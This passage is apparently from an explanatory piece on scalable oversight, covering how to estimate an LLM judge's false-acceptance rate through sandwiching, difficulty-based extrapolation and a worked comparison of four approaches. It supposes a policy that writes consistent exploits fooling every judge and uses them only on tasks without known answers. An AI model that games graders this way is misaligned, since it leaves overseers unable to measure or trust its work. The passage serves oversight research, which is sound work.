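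It is harder to know whether an error rate measured on one set of tasks applies to another. Zhang and Martinez tested all seven judges without reference answers on two sets of problems. Every judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the easier set, but none did on the harder set. A developer who had answers only for the easier problems would have expected every judge to be at least somewhat useful on the harder ones. The harder set had only 100 problems, 24 of them with right answers, so the rates are uncertain, but all seven judges failed in the same way.

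A related method, called sandwiching, uses tasks that are too hard for the grader but not for the people who provide the gold labels. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) had non-specialists answer difficult questions with help from a language model, then checked the results against known answers. The method gets its name because the model's ability lies between that of the non-specialists and the experts. Developers can create the same gap between grader and labelers by giving a rater less time, hiding a source text or using a smaller judge.

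Sandwiching tests whether an oversight method works when the grader knows less than the policy, which ordinary tasks with known answers may not test. However, a grader with limited time or knowledge may make different mistakes from an expert at the limit of human knowledge. For example, a rater given three minutes may miss a contradiction that anyone would find in an hour, but more time may not help an expert check a proof that no living mathematician understands.

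Developers can partly test whether error rates carry over by sorting the tasks with known answers by difficulty. They predict the judge's error rate on the hardest group using only the easier ones, then check the prediction against the hardest group's answers. If the prediction fails, they have a strong reason not to extrapolate further. Success is weaker evidence, because the tasks without answers may differ in other ways. For example, tasks with known answers are more likely to have appeared in the policy's training data, so the policy may solve them honestly and use exploits only on new ones.

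### Four estimates for one judge

The trained policy from the earlier example shows how much the four approaches' estimates can differ. Suppose the policy always writes an exploit with the same wrong result on a fifth of the problems. On the rest, three-quarters of its answers are right and a quarter contain ordinary mistakes, which all lead to different results. The developer plants only ordinary mistakes, checks two answers per problem for contradictions, and has hidden answers only for easier tasks. On those tasks, 75% of the policy's answers are right, 20% contain ordinary mistakes and 5% are exploits.

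| Approach | Judge A's false-acceptance mass |
|---|---|
| Agreement between three judges | 0.05 |
| Planted flaws | At most 0.10 |
| Contradictory verdicts | At least 0.03 |
| Hidden answers on easier tasks | 0.09 |
| True value | 0.21 |

The only correct conclusion comes from the contradictions, which occur in about 6% of the pairs, but it is also the least informative. Checking more answers per problem would raise the lower bound towards 0.05 but no further, because the exploits never contradict each other.

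The first three results don't conflict, so the developer wouldn't find a problem by comparing them. But on the easier tasks, the three-judge calculation gives a false-acceptance mass of 0.05, while the hidden answers give the true value of 0.09. This gap shows that the judges share mistakes, so the developer shouldn't trust the calculation on the harder tasks either. The developer can also use hidden answers to check whether the judge misses the planted flaws as often as it misses the policy's own mistakes.

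Even together, the four approaches can't rule out an exploit that every available judge accepts, that nobody thought to plant, that always leads to the same wrong result, and that the policy uses only on tasks without known answers. They can prove that a judge makes mistakes on such tasks, but they can't prove that its error rate is low.
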